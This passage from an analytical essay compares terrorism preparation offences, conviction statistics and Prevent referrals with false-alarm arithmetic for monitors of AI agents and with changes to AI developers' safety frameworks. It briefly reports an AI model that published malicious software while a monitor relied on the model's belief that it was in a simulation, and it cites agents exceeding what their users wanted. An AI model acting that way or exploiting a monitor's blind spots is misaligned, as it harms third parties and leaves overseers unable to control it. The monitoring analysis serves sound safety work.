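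The conviction rate was 93%, but 36 of the 62 people convicted had pleaded guilty. Courts convicted 26 of the 31 who contested the charges, a rate of 84%, which is still high. No section 5 defendant was acquitted, but seven cases are too few to establish an error rate, and prosecutors presumably drop the weakest cases before trial.

Most doubtful cases drop out between arrest and charge. From 2018 to 2024, an average of 45% of terrorism-related arrests led to a charge. Not all the other arrests were false alarms, because some suspects received cautions, others were handed over to the immigration authorities, and the police may have been right about some people without being able to prove it.

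The Home Office does not have sentence lengths for defendants the CPS prosecuted after March 2024, so it cannot publish an up-to-date average for section 5. Sentences in individual cases range from one year for Abbas Iqbal to life with a minimum of 37 years for Walid Saadaoui. The closest general figures cover all 46 terrorist prisoners released in the year to September 2025, of whom 28 had sentences of four years or more, 16 had shorter sentences and none had a life sentence.

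Even a correct section 5 conviction may not involve a planned attack in Britain. In August 2026 a jury unanimously convicted Mohamed Mohamoud, a 22-year-old security guard from Bristol, of preparing terrorist acts. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Islamist terrorist convicted of travelling to Somalia to join Daesh* (2026) reports that he flew to Somalia in January 2025 to join Daesh (Islamic State) and came back in March. Police went to arrest him more than ten months after his return. Totals of section 5 convictions count his case the same as that of a man convicted after setting out to kill someone with a knife.

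### The missing German figures

Section 89a has led to an average of about six convictions a year, but the number of investigations that prosecutors dropped matters more here, because a dropped case is at least a possible false alarm. Nobody can work out that number from the published statistics. When members of parliament asked for it, the government answered in a paper printed by the Deutscher Bundestag that the prosecution statistics group offences together instead of listing each one separately.

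*Statistiken zu den Ermittlungsverfahren bzw. Aburteilungen* (2017), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the parliament's research service, reports that Germany has no statistics that track a case from the first report to the verdict. The police count suspected cases, prosecutors count the proceedings they close, and the courts count judgments, but nobody links the three. The police figures also include young children and people too ill to be criminally responsible. The research service asked the federal criminal police for figures on section 89a and several related offences, but the police said they could not supply even estimates.

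The same gap could easily arise between AI companies. If one developer counts alerts, another counts halted tasks and a regulator counts only confirmed incidents, nobody will be able to work out what share of alerts was justified. Numbering each alert and recording its outcome would take little effort if developers did it from the start.

### 43 disrupted plots

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave a more encouraging figure in October 2024. The Independent reported him as saying that MI5 and the police had disrupted 43 late-stage attack plots since March 2017. The BBC's *Russia on mission to cause mayhem on UK streets, warns MI5* described all 43 as plots to commit mass murder, involving firearms and explosives. But The Independent quotes McCallum as saying only that "some of those plotters" were trying to get such weapons in the final days of planning.

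A year later he reported 19 late-stage plots since the start of 2020, and "many hundreds of developing threats" (BBC, *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief*). If MI5 counted the same way both times, at least 24 of the original 43 plots date from before 2020, and the rate fell from at least eight a year to between three and four.

The count alone isn't enough to tell whether that fall is good or bad news. There may have been fewer plots, or MI5 may have missed more of them. MI5 may also have intervened earlier, so that fewer plots reached a late stage, in which case better prevention would make its record look thinner.

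*The Evolving Terror Threat to the UK*, from the London defence and security think tank RUSI, notes that three terrorist attacks took place between July 2021 and November 2022, while MI5 disrupted eight late-stage plots. If all eight plots would otherwise have gone ahead, the authorities stopped eight attacks out of 11, but if only three would have, they stopped three out of six.

Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth because, as Edwards pointed out, an arrest prevents anyone from seeing how the plot would have ended, and a conviction establishes only what the plotter intended. A randomised experiment would give a clear answer, but no government could consider leaving half of the plotters alone and counting the deaths.

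The uncertainty is probably smallest for the 43 late-stage plots and largest for the hundreds of developing threats, which are the cases an early line mostly affects. McCallum told reporters that "sorting the real plotters from armchair extremists is an exacting task". He was talking about people on the internet, but anyone who has to act on early signs faces the same difficulty.

### Research on prevention and prediction

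The Home Office calls conviction in court "one of the most effective tools we have to stop terrorists" in its *Counter-terrorism disruptive powers report 2025* (2026). To test this claim, researchers would need to compare what happened with a good estimate of what would have happened without the convictions, not just count them. They have rarely managed to make that comparison.

In *Are counter-terrorism strategies effective?*, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven evaluations rigorous enough to include. The best result was for airport metal detectors, which reduced hijackings, though terrorists may have switched to other kinds of attack. Fortifying embassies had no clear benefit, and military retaliation was followed by more attacks in the short term. The review appeared in the year section 5 came into force, so it could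 not assess the offence. Though old, the review is still a useful warning that a measure can be popular, expensive and plausible without anyone knowing whether it works.

There is much more research on predicting violence, because courts and hospitals have used risk assessment tools for decades and often release the people they assess. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour in 73 samples involving 24 827 people* (Fazel, Singh, Doll and colleagues, 2012) combined the results. Nearly a quarter of the people went on to offend over an average of about four years. Of those whom the violence tools rated as moderate or high risk, 41% later committed a violent offence, while 91% of those rated low risk did not.

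The tools are therefore fairly good at identifying people who can safely be released but poor at identifying those who will be violent. A judge who detained everyone above the high-risk cutoff would lock up more people who would not have been violent than people who would.

Prediction was also easier in these studies than it is for MI5, because most of the people assessed were prisoners or psychiatric patients, among whom later offending was common. A tool of the same quality would be wrong far more often about people who post violent threats, because so few of them ever attack anyone.

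### How Prevent sifts school-massacre referrals

British teachers, police officers, doctors and others refer someone to a government programme called Prevent if they fear that the person is being drawn into terrorism. A referral is not a criminal accusation and leaves no criminal record. The police screen it, and if they see a risk of radicalisation, a panel of local officials discusses the case and may adopt it. Adoption usually means offering the person mentoring or other support, which they can refuse.

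*Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2024) records 6,922 referrals in the year to March 2024. Panels discussed 893 of them and adopted 512. Of the 6,922 referrals, 162 were about a possible interest in school massacres, and these progressed further through the process than most.

| Stage | All referrals | School-massacre concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Referred | 6,922 | 162 |
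| Discussed at a panel | 893 (13%) | 31 (19%) |
| Adopted | 512 (7%) | 19 (12%) |

The 19 school-massacre referrals that were adopted were not necessarily dangerous. Adoption does not mean that a panel expects an attack, and panels adopt some people simply to assess them further. The other 143 referrals were not necessarily false alarms either. Some were not adopted because the person would not consent, and the group recorded as needing no further action includes people whose risk was too high for Prevent to manage as well as people who posed no risk.

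The figures count referrals, so a child appears twice if two teachers report them. They also omit some adopted cases because some police forces stopped using the old computer system before its replacement arrived.

The accuracy of the panels' decisions depends on what people did afterwards. Of the 286 people who were adopted and left the programme during the year, 254 left with no remaining concerns about radicalisation, but that was the judgement of the officials who had been supporting them. Nobody has a comparable group who received no support. When the panels never saw a person, a mistake comes to light only if the consequences are terrible. For example, Furneaux reports in *School Prevent referrals rise but fewer get support* that the Southport killer had previously been referred three times.

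The figures show a first stage that takes little effort, followed by more careful ones. Of the people they screened out, the police sent 4,514 to other services, such as schools and local authorities, so even an unfounded worry about terrorism often led to some help. A system like this can tolerate many false alarms at the first stage, and it will need to, because referrals have since reached a record high (CNA's *UK reports record numbers referred to anti-radicalisation scheme* (2026)).

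### Why rare failures produce so many false alarms

AI agents have the same problem as Prevent, on a larger scale. The following numbers are invented to illustrate it.

Suppose a company runs an agent 100,000 times in a month, and in ten of those runs the agent is on its way to causing harm. The base rate is then one in 10,000. The company has a detector that catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs. It produces nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, because there are so many more harmless runs than harmful ones. An engineer who opens an alert has less than a 1% chance of finding a real case.

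Now the company adds a second, independent check that looks only at the flagged runs. It confirms 80% of the real cases among them and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Real cases flagged | Real cases missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 9 | 1 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Both checks | About 7 | About 3 | 10 | 42% |

The improvement is enormous, and the price is about two more missed cases. In general, if b is the base rate, s₁ and s₂ are the shares of real cases that each check catches, and f₁ and f₂ are the shares of harmless runs that each wrongly flags, the share of final alerts that are real is

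b·s₁·s₂ / (b·s₁·s₂ + (1 − b)·f₁·f₂).

The false-alarm rates matter so much because b is tiny and 1 − b is nearly 1. Reducing f₁ from 1% to 0.1% would help far more than doubling the number of real cases the detectors catch.

These figures assume that the two checks are independent. Suppose both are language models that read the agent's written reasoning, and the reasoning for a certain kind of harmless database job always sounds sinister. A job that triggers a false alarm from the first check will then tend to trigger one from the second. If the second check wrongly confirms half of the first one's false alarms, 500 remain and only about 1.4% of the final alerts are real, so the second check adds little.

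Shared blind spots are just as bad when a company tries to reduce misses by acting if either check raises an alarm. The company would catch 98% of real cases if the checks were independent, but only 90% if the second check missed everything the first one missed. Anthropic's monitor relied on Claude Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation, and adding a second monitor that relied on the same belief would not have helped. A better second monitor would ignore the agent's reasoning and look at which computers it had contacted.

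In one respect, though, 1,000 false alarms about AI agents are easier to deal with than 1,000 about people. If the same database job causes 700 of them, an engineer can clear them all by investigating that job once and correcting the detector, whereas police who have wrongly suspected 700 people have to investigate each person separately.

A simple conduct rule, such as a ban on using unassigned passwords, can also produce almost nothing but false alarms. A monitor may be right every time it reports a violation, but nearly all the agents it reports may be harmless. The company could reduce these alarms by giving agents the passwords they need for their work, which would make the remaining violations more suspicious.

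### Error rates of AI safeguards

Developers have published some measured error rates, though for different tasks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that check what users ask a chatbot and what it answers, mainly to stop it from helping with dangerous weapons. In a test with 10,000 automatically generated attempts to get round the model's safeguards, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The company's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer version.

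For a service that handles a million conversations a day, that is a drop from about 3,800 refusals a day to 500, which is rapid progress for one year. The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because the first is an increase over what the model already refused and the second is a rate. Some of the refused requests were presumably dangerous, so the true false-alarm rates could be slightly lower.

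Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) provides the closest published figures for agents. It describes a setting that lets the company's coding agent work without asking a human to approve each action. A two-stage classifier checks the actions instead. In a sample of real traffic, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of actions, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. The full system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

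| Safeguard | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot filters, 2025 | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | 4.4% of automated attacks |
| Chatbot filters, 2026 | 0.05% of traffic refused | No comparable figure |
| Coding agent, 2026 | 0.4% of actions | 17% of 52 real cases |

The agent classifier's 17% miss rate is not directly comparable with the 2025 filters' 4.4%, because the classifier has a harder task. Recognising instructions for a nerve agent is easier than recognising which files a user meant by "clean up the old files". Fifty-two cases are also too few to estimate the classifier's miss rate precisely.

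The false-alarm rate of 0.4% applies to each action, and an agent may take hundreds of actions in a job. If the errors were independent, a harmless job of 200 actions would have a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. This would be intolerable if every block ended the job, but only a minor nuisance if the agent could try a safer way of doing the same thing.

### What each kind of mistake costs

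In the earlier example of a £50,000 theft, each mistaken halt cost a user £500, so halting was worthwhile when an alert had at least a 1% chance of being real. Alerts from the first detector fall just short of that. Over the month, halting on every one would prevent £450,000 of thefts but cost users about £500,000. Halting only after the second check confirms an alert would prevent about £360,000 of thefts and cost users £5,000.

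The second check is not always worth waiting for, however. It misses about two real cases that the first detector caught, but avoids 990 mistaken halts, which would have cost £495,000. If each real case would do more than about £275,000 of damage, the company should halt on the first alert and accept the complaints. The loss would be well above that figure for an agent that can damage a hospital's computers, and well below it for one that can only send embarrassing emails.

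Nobody can quantify the harm of a false alarm or a missed case under section 5, so the two can't be weighed by calculation. The standard of proof is also the same in every case, whereas a developer can choose a different balance between the two errors for each kind of agent and change it the following week.

But false alarms and misses do not harm the developer equally. A false alarm annoys a paying customer, who may leave, while a miss often harms third parties, such as the organisations that installed the malicious software Mythos 5 had published. A company that adjusts its detector until customers stop complaining will therefore tend to set it too leniently, even if it has measured both error rates perfectly.

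## Whether early lines spread to more conduct

A common warning about preparation offences is that a country which accepts one early line will later draw it earlier still, or copy it into areas where it does not belong. This warning can be checked because legislatures have to change the law in public, whereas a company can loosen its detector in an afternoon without telling anyone.

| Year | Britain | Germany |
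|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Possessing articles for terrorism; collecting or possessing useful information | |
| 2006 | Preparing terrorist acts | |
| 2009 | | Preparing a serious act of violence, by a short list of means |
| 2015 | | Leaving Germany, or trying to, for terrorism or training |
| 2019 | Viewing useful information online, even once | |
| 2023 | Preparing certain acts for a foreign power | |
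| 2026 | Offences concerning bodies involved in foreign threats | More planned crimes, ordinary dangerous tools, entering Germany, most attempts to prepare |

British law has not moved the line steadily further from harm. The offences furthest from harm, on possessing articles and information, came six years before section 5, and Lee notes that possessing articles was already an offence under a temporary Act of 1989. The line moved earlier most clearly in 2019, when Parliament extended the information offence to cover opening the material online, even once. The change had a practical reason, since someone who streams a bomb-making video learns as much as someone who downloads it. But Lee thinks the change arguably puts too much distance between the act and any harm, and leaves too much to prosecutors' discretion.

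Most of the other British extensions have been to new kinds of harm. The National Security Act 2023 made it a crime to prepare for acts such as sabotage or serious violence on behalf of a foreign power. The offence is roughly section 5 with a different purpose. The 2026 Act copied another part of terrorism law, the power to ban organisations. Its long title, in UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Bill* (2026), refers to designating bodies involved in "foreign power threat activity" and creating offences relating to them. *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, gives belonging to such a body and raising support for it as examples of such offences.

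The same document promised a further National Security Bill, which would bring the treatment of state threats closer to that of terrorism. Courts could supervise the most serious offenders for longer, and those released on licence could face lie-detector tests. Once terrorism law contains a power, its absence elsewhere starts to look like an oversight, and ministers described these changes as closing gaps.

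Germany's offence now applies earlier and covers more conduct. The travel provision of 2015 punished attempts to set out for training, and the 2026 reform extended the offence to preparation for many more crimes. Much of the pressure to expand it came from the UN Security Council in 2014 and the EU directive in 2017. EU law also makes the expansion hard to reverse, because a member state that repealed its offence would be in breach. However, the Bundestag refused to add scouting to the offence, and it wrote the requirement of firm resolve into the statute.

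Other countries have drawn similar lines. In 2020 a New Zealand judge refused to let prosecutors bring a terrorism charge against a man who had bought a knife, because planning an attack was not a crime there. The next year he stabbed shoppers in an Auckland supermarket. That same month the minister Kris Faafoi, quoted in Inside Government, argued for a new offence of planning or preparing a terrorist act. In *Fighting Antisemitism and Keeping Guns Out of the Hands of Terrorists*, Doolan (2026) welcomed a Queensland offence of preparing or planning an attack likely to cause death or grievous bodily harm. She described the offence as not depending on a political cause.

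### The Southport murders

Britain may soon take the same step because of an attack on 29 July 2024. Axel Rudakubana, aged 17, murdered three girls, Elsie Dot Stancombe, Bebe King and Alice da Silva Aguiar, at a Taylor Swift-themed children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. He also tried to murder eight other children and two adults.

Public bodies already knew a good deal about the Southport attacker. In *The Southport Inquiry*, Shabana Mahmood, then Home Secretary, summarised a public inquiry's findings for MPs on 13 April 2026. Police had answered five calls to his home and had once dealt with him for carrying a knife in public. A court had convicted him of a violent assault. Prevent had received three referrals about him, but officials considered each one separately. The police should have sent him to a panel that could assess the danger, but they judged him unsuitable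 because he had no fixed ideology, which the guidance at the time did not require.

The murders were also not terrorism in law, because prosecutors had no evidence that he wanted to advance a cause. A court did convict him of possessing an al-Qaeda manual, but people who read such material may be more interested in the violence than in the cause.

The terrorism label made little difference to his punishment. Murder is the same crime whether or not it is terrorism, and the judge thought him as culpable as a terrorist murderer. According to Hall, the real purpose of the definition is to give the authorities special powers to intervene early. The case therefore raised the question of whether they should have those powers against people who are fascinated by violence but have no cause to advance.

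### Hall's review

In January 2025 the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, spoke of violence "clearly intended to terrorise", and the Home Secretary asked Hall to examine the law. Hall reported on 13 March and advised against widening the definition of terrorism.

His main reason was that a growing number of other laws depend on the definition. If Parliament added extreme violence to it, every offence and power that relies on it would also widen. The police could hold more suspects for up to 14 days without charge, and a person who organised football violence might face restrictions designed for suspected terrorists. People who swapped violent war footage could risk prosecution for encouraging terrorism. Hall warned of "major false positives", meaning prosecutions of people who were clearly not terrorists.

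He also tried narrower wording and found it did not work. Nearly all violence terrorises somebody, so Starmer's phrase would have covered far too much. A reference to mass death "for its own sake" would have left courts arguing about mixed motives, and the police would have had to treat almost every multiple killing as possible terrorism until they knew the motive.

But Hall found a gap in the ordinary criminal law. In his example, a man writes secret plans for a massacre by hand. Prosecutors could charge him under section 5 if he had a political cause, but without one they could not charge him for making the plans. Hall recommended a new offence, with a maximum sentence of life, for anyone who intends to kill two or more people and engages in "any conduct in preparation".

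The proposal covers the same broad range of conduct as section 5, but replaces the terrorist purpose with a minimum number of intended deaths. If Marsh wanted to kill the minister because she had once sacked him, he would still fall outside the proposal in February, since he intends to kill only one person. If he also meant to kill her bodyguard, he could get a life sentence for the same notebook.

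Hall acknowledged that such offences are dangerous because they give the authorities a great deal of power and depend on police, prosecutors and juries "not making terrible mistakes about a person's true intentions". He also noted that other serious charges are often available unless a lone planner is particularly careful.

Hall's examples support that last point. He listed ten cases of extreme violence, real or threatened, that prosecutors had not treated as terrorism. In four of them nobody was hurt: two teenagers who planned a school massacre together, a man who left a bomb on a London Underground train, a man who hoarded explosive material, and a man who tried to buy a pistol on the dark web. Prosecutors found another serious charge in all four cases. This suggests that fairly few people fall into the gap, though it does not prove that nobody does, because a raid that turned up only a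 notebook would have produced no trial for Hall to list.

The gap also probably does not explain what happened in Southport. Rudakubana already owned a manual that was illegal to possess, and the police could have arrested him for it if they had found it in time. The inquiry mainly blamed agencies for failing to share what they knew or to take responsibility for him, and a new offence would not have made anyone investigate him.

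### From recommendation to promise

The government accepted Hall's advice on the definition on the day he published it. In its Commons statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), it pointed to a bill already before Parliament that would create an offence of possessing weapons with violent intent. Hall had thought the proposed maximum sentence of four years was too low for someone planning to kill. The bill has since become the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

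Progress on the preparation offence was slower:

- **Summer 2025.** Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, said the new offence would resemble the one for terrorism, according to the BBC's *New criminal offence to target violence-obsessed suspects earlier*.
- **April 2026.** Mahmood promised legislation "as soon as parliamentary time allows".
- **May 2026.** The King's Speech put the offence in the planned National Security Bill, with unspecified safeguards so that it would cover only people who pose a genuine risk.
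- **July 2026.** The UK Government's response to the inquiry still said "we will legislate".

There is no sign that the offence had become law by the start of December 2026, more than two years after the murders. Its definition, including the number of intended victims, was therefore still undecided.

The promised bill would also criminalise creating and sharing the most harmful violent material, such as content that glorifies serious violence. The government says it will protect free expression and legitimate public-interest work. Even so, the offence comes close to one of the results Hall wanted to avoid when he worried about people who share war footage. Ministers did not change the definition of terrorism, but the new offence may still cover some of those people.

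Parliament can move much faster. Ministers introduced the National Security (State Threats) Bill on 9 June, and the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 6 July, according to UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Act 2026* (2026). Alicia Kearns, for the Conservatives, supported the bill but objected to rushing a permanent change to the criminal law, as Westminster Brief's *National Security (State Threats) Bill (Allocation of Time)* (2026) reports. The Lords debated it over two days. The minister's reply to the Lords Constitution Committee appeared on 22 July, too late to influence any vote. Jeremy Corbyn called the bill "an alarming expansion of state power" in the Morning Star's *Corbyn warns of new Labour threat to freedoms* (2026).

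### Unprincipled growth or repair

One reading of this history is that preparation offences have no natural limit. Edwards's account of "counter-law" fits this reading well, since each new offence gives the police another way to interrupt people they find worrying. Another reading is that legislators are fixing faults that real cases have exposed. The best example is the New Zealand judgment, in which a court identified a gap in the law that prevented it from trying a man for planning an attack, and he then carried one out.

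The second reading explains the timing better. Section 5 followed the London bombings, Germany added ordinary tools to its offence after attacks with knives and vehicles, and the proposed British offence followed Southport. The first reading explains the wording better. In 2006 the gap in the law was for people who planned alone or had not settled on a particular attack, but Parliament wrote the offence to cover any conduct by anyone. In 2019 it could have limited the viewing offence to people who viewed the material repeatedly or meant to use it.

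The aim of closing gaps in the law also provides no stopping point. If planning a massacre for a cause is a crime, it seems odd to allow planning one without a cause. If Parliament then makes it a crime to plan two murders, the lack of an offence for planning a single murder will look like the next gap. Queensland's offence, as Doolan described it, already requires no minimum number of deaths. Even if each step is reasonable, a country can end up with the general offence of preparing for crime that the Law Commission rejected.

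So far, though, preparation offences have spread mostly among grave harms. The prediction that early lines will spread has held for terrorism, hostile state activity and perhaps mass killing, but not for crime in general. Neither Britain nor Germany, for example, has a general offence of preparing to steal.

### What held the line

Courts have narrowed several offences but rarely blocked one. After the House of Lords examined an older possession offence in *Kebilene* (1999), Parliament reduced what the accused has to prove. In *Zafar* the Court of Appeal required a direct connection between an object and terrorism. Germany's Federal Court of Justice required the accused to have firm resolve, though it upheld the travel provision. Judges have also widened these laws. In *Rowe* (2007) the Court of Appeal held that a notebook on operating a mortar counted as an "article", which brought documents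 within an offence better suited to explosives. The House of Lords later rejected the generous reading of "reasonable excuse".

Independent review had a more visible effect. Parliament has changed the definition of terrorism only twice in 25 years, to add international governmental organisations and racial causes, and Hall's refusal prevented a third change at a time of intense public anger. But he also recommended the mass-killing offence and came up with the ban-like power in the 2026 Act. A reviewer who knows the system well will notice gaps in it as well as excesses.

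Expiry dates have worked in one case. The Act that created section 5 also let the police hold terrorism suspects for up to 28 days before charge, but only if Parliament renewed the power every year. The government had wanted 90 days. In 2011 ministers let the power lapse, and the limit fell back to 14 days, where it remains. Section 5 has no expiry date, so nobody has had to argue for keeping it.

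Elsewhere, renewal has often become routine. Britain's "temporary" terrorism Acts began in 1974 and lasted until the permanent Act of 2000. In Australia, several security powers were due to expire on 7 December 2026. On 12 August, the government introduced a bill to extend them. Wallace (2026), an opposition MP, complained about the delay but said his side would not oppose the bill. *What is Before Parliament?* (Ghazi, 2026) describes a similar British bill that keeps the Armed Forces Act from lapsing at the end of the year. Few MPs would vote to abolish the army or want to be responsible for dropping a security power shortly before an attack. An expiry date seems to help most when the power is unpopular and the country can return to a familiar older rule.

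### AI developers' lines since 2023

The leading AI developers published their first red lines at about the same time. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three set capability thresholds and described the safeguards a model would need once it reached them. They have since revised these documents several times, and some changes have widened what the red lines cover while others have narrowed it.

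| Date | Developer | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped tracking persuasion as a severe-risk category, leaving it to other policies | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its next security level had to stop | Looser |
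| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation | Tighter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to stop training, even alone, whenever its safeguards were not ready | Looser |
| August to October 2026 | OpenAI | Added a line based on conduct, then automatic halts and a ban on internet access in training | Tighter |

Some rules were loosened just before they would have applied. Anthropic narrowed its security standard about a week before first applying it to a model, Claude Opus 4. Charitably, a company may study a rule closely only when it has to follow it, and then discover that a requirement is unrealistic. But a company that wanted to release its model on time would have done the same.

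A developer can also keep a line's wording but change how it decides whether a model has crossed it. In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model did so well on most of the automated tests that the tests could no longer rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Eleven thought it unlikely that the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. Three thought it likely, and two thought it possible already. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. In its final count, none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. Anthropic described no similar follow-up with the eleven whose answers allowed it to proceed.

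Commercial pressure probably explains part of this pattern. A minister who leaves a gap in terrorism law will take the blame for the next attack, while the people whom a broad offence catches by mistake are few and unpopular. A developer has the opposite incentives, because a strict line delays its own product while a missed danger may mostly hurt other people. Two of the changes in the table involve rivals. OpenAI's clause concerns competitors, and Anthropic abandoned a promise that it thought would achieve little if others carried on training.

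But competitive pressure does not always lead developers to loosen their rules. OpenAI tightened its rules in 2026 although it considered its pause a competitive disadvantage, and Google DeepMind added manipulation to the risks it tracks a few months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. OpenAI's changes followed the attack on Hugging Face and the September breach, much as section 5 followed the London bombings. Incidents seem to lead both lawmakers and developers to draw lines at an earlier stage. Between incidents, criminal statutes mostly stay as they are, while developers have a reason to relax their rules.

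Unlike suspects under the Terrorism Act, AI developers also write the rules that bind them, so they can change a rule shortly before anyone checks whether they have complied with it.
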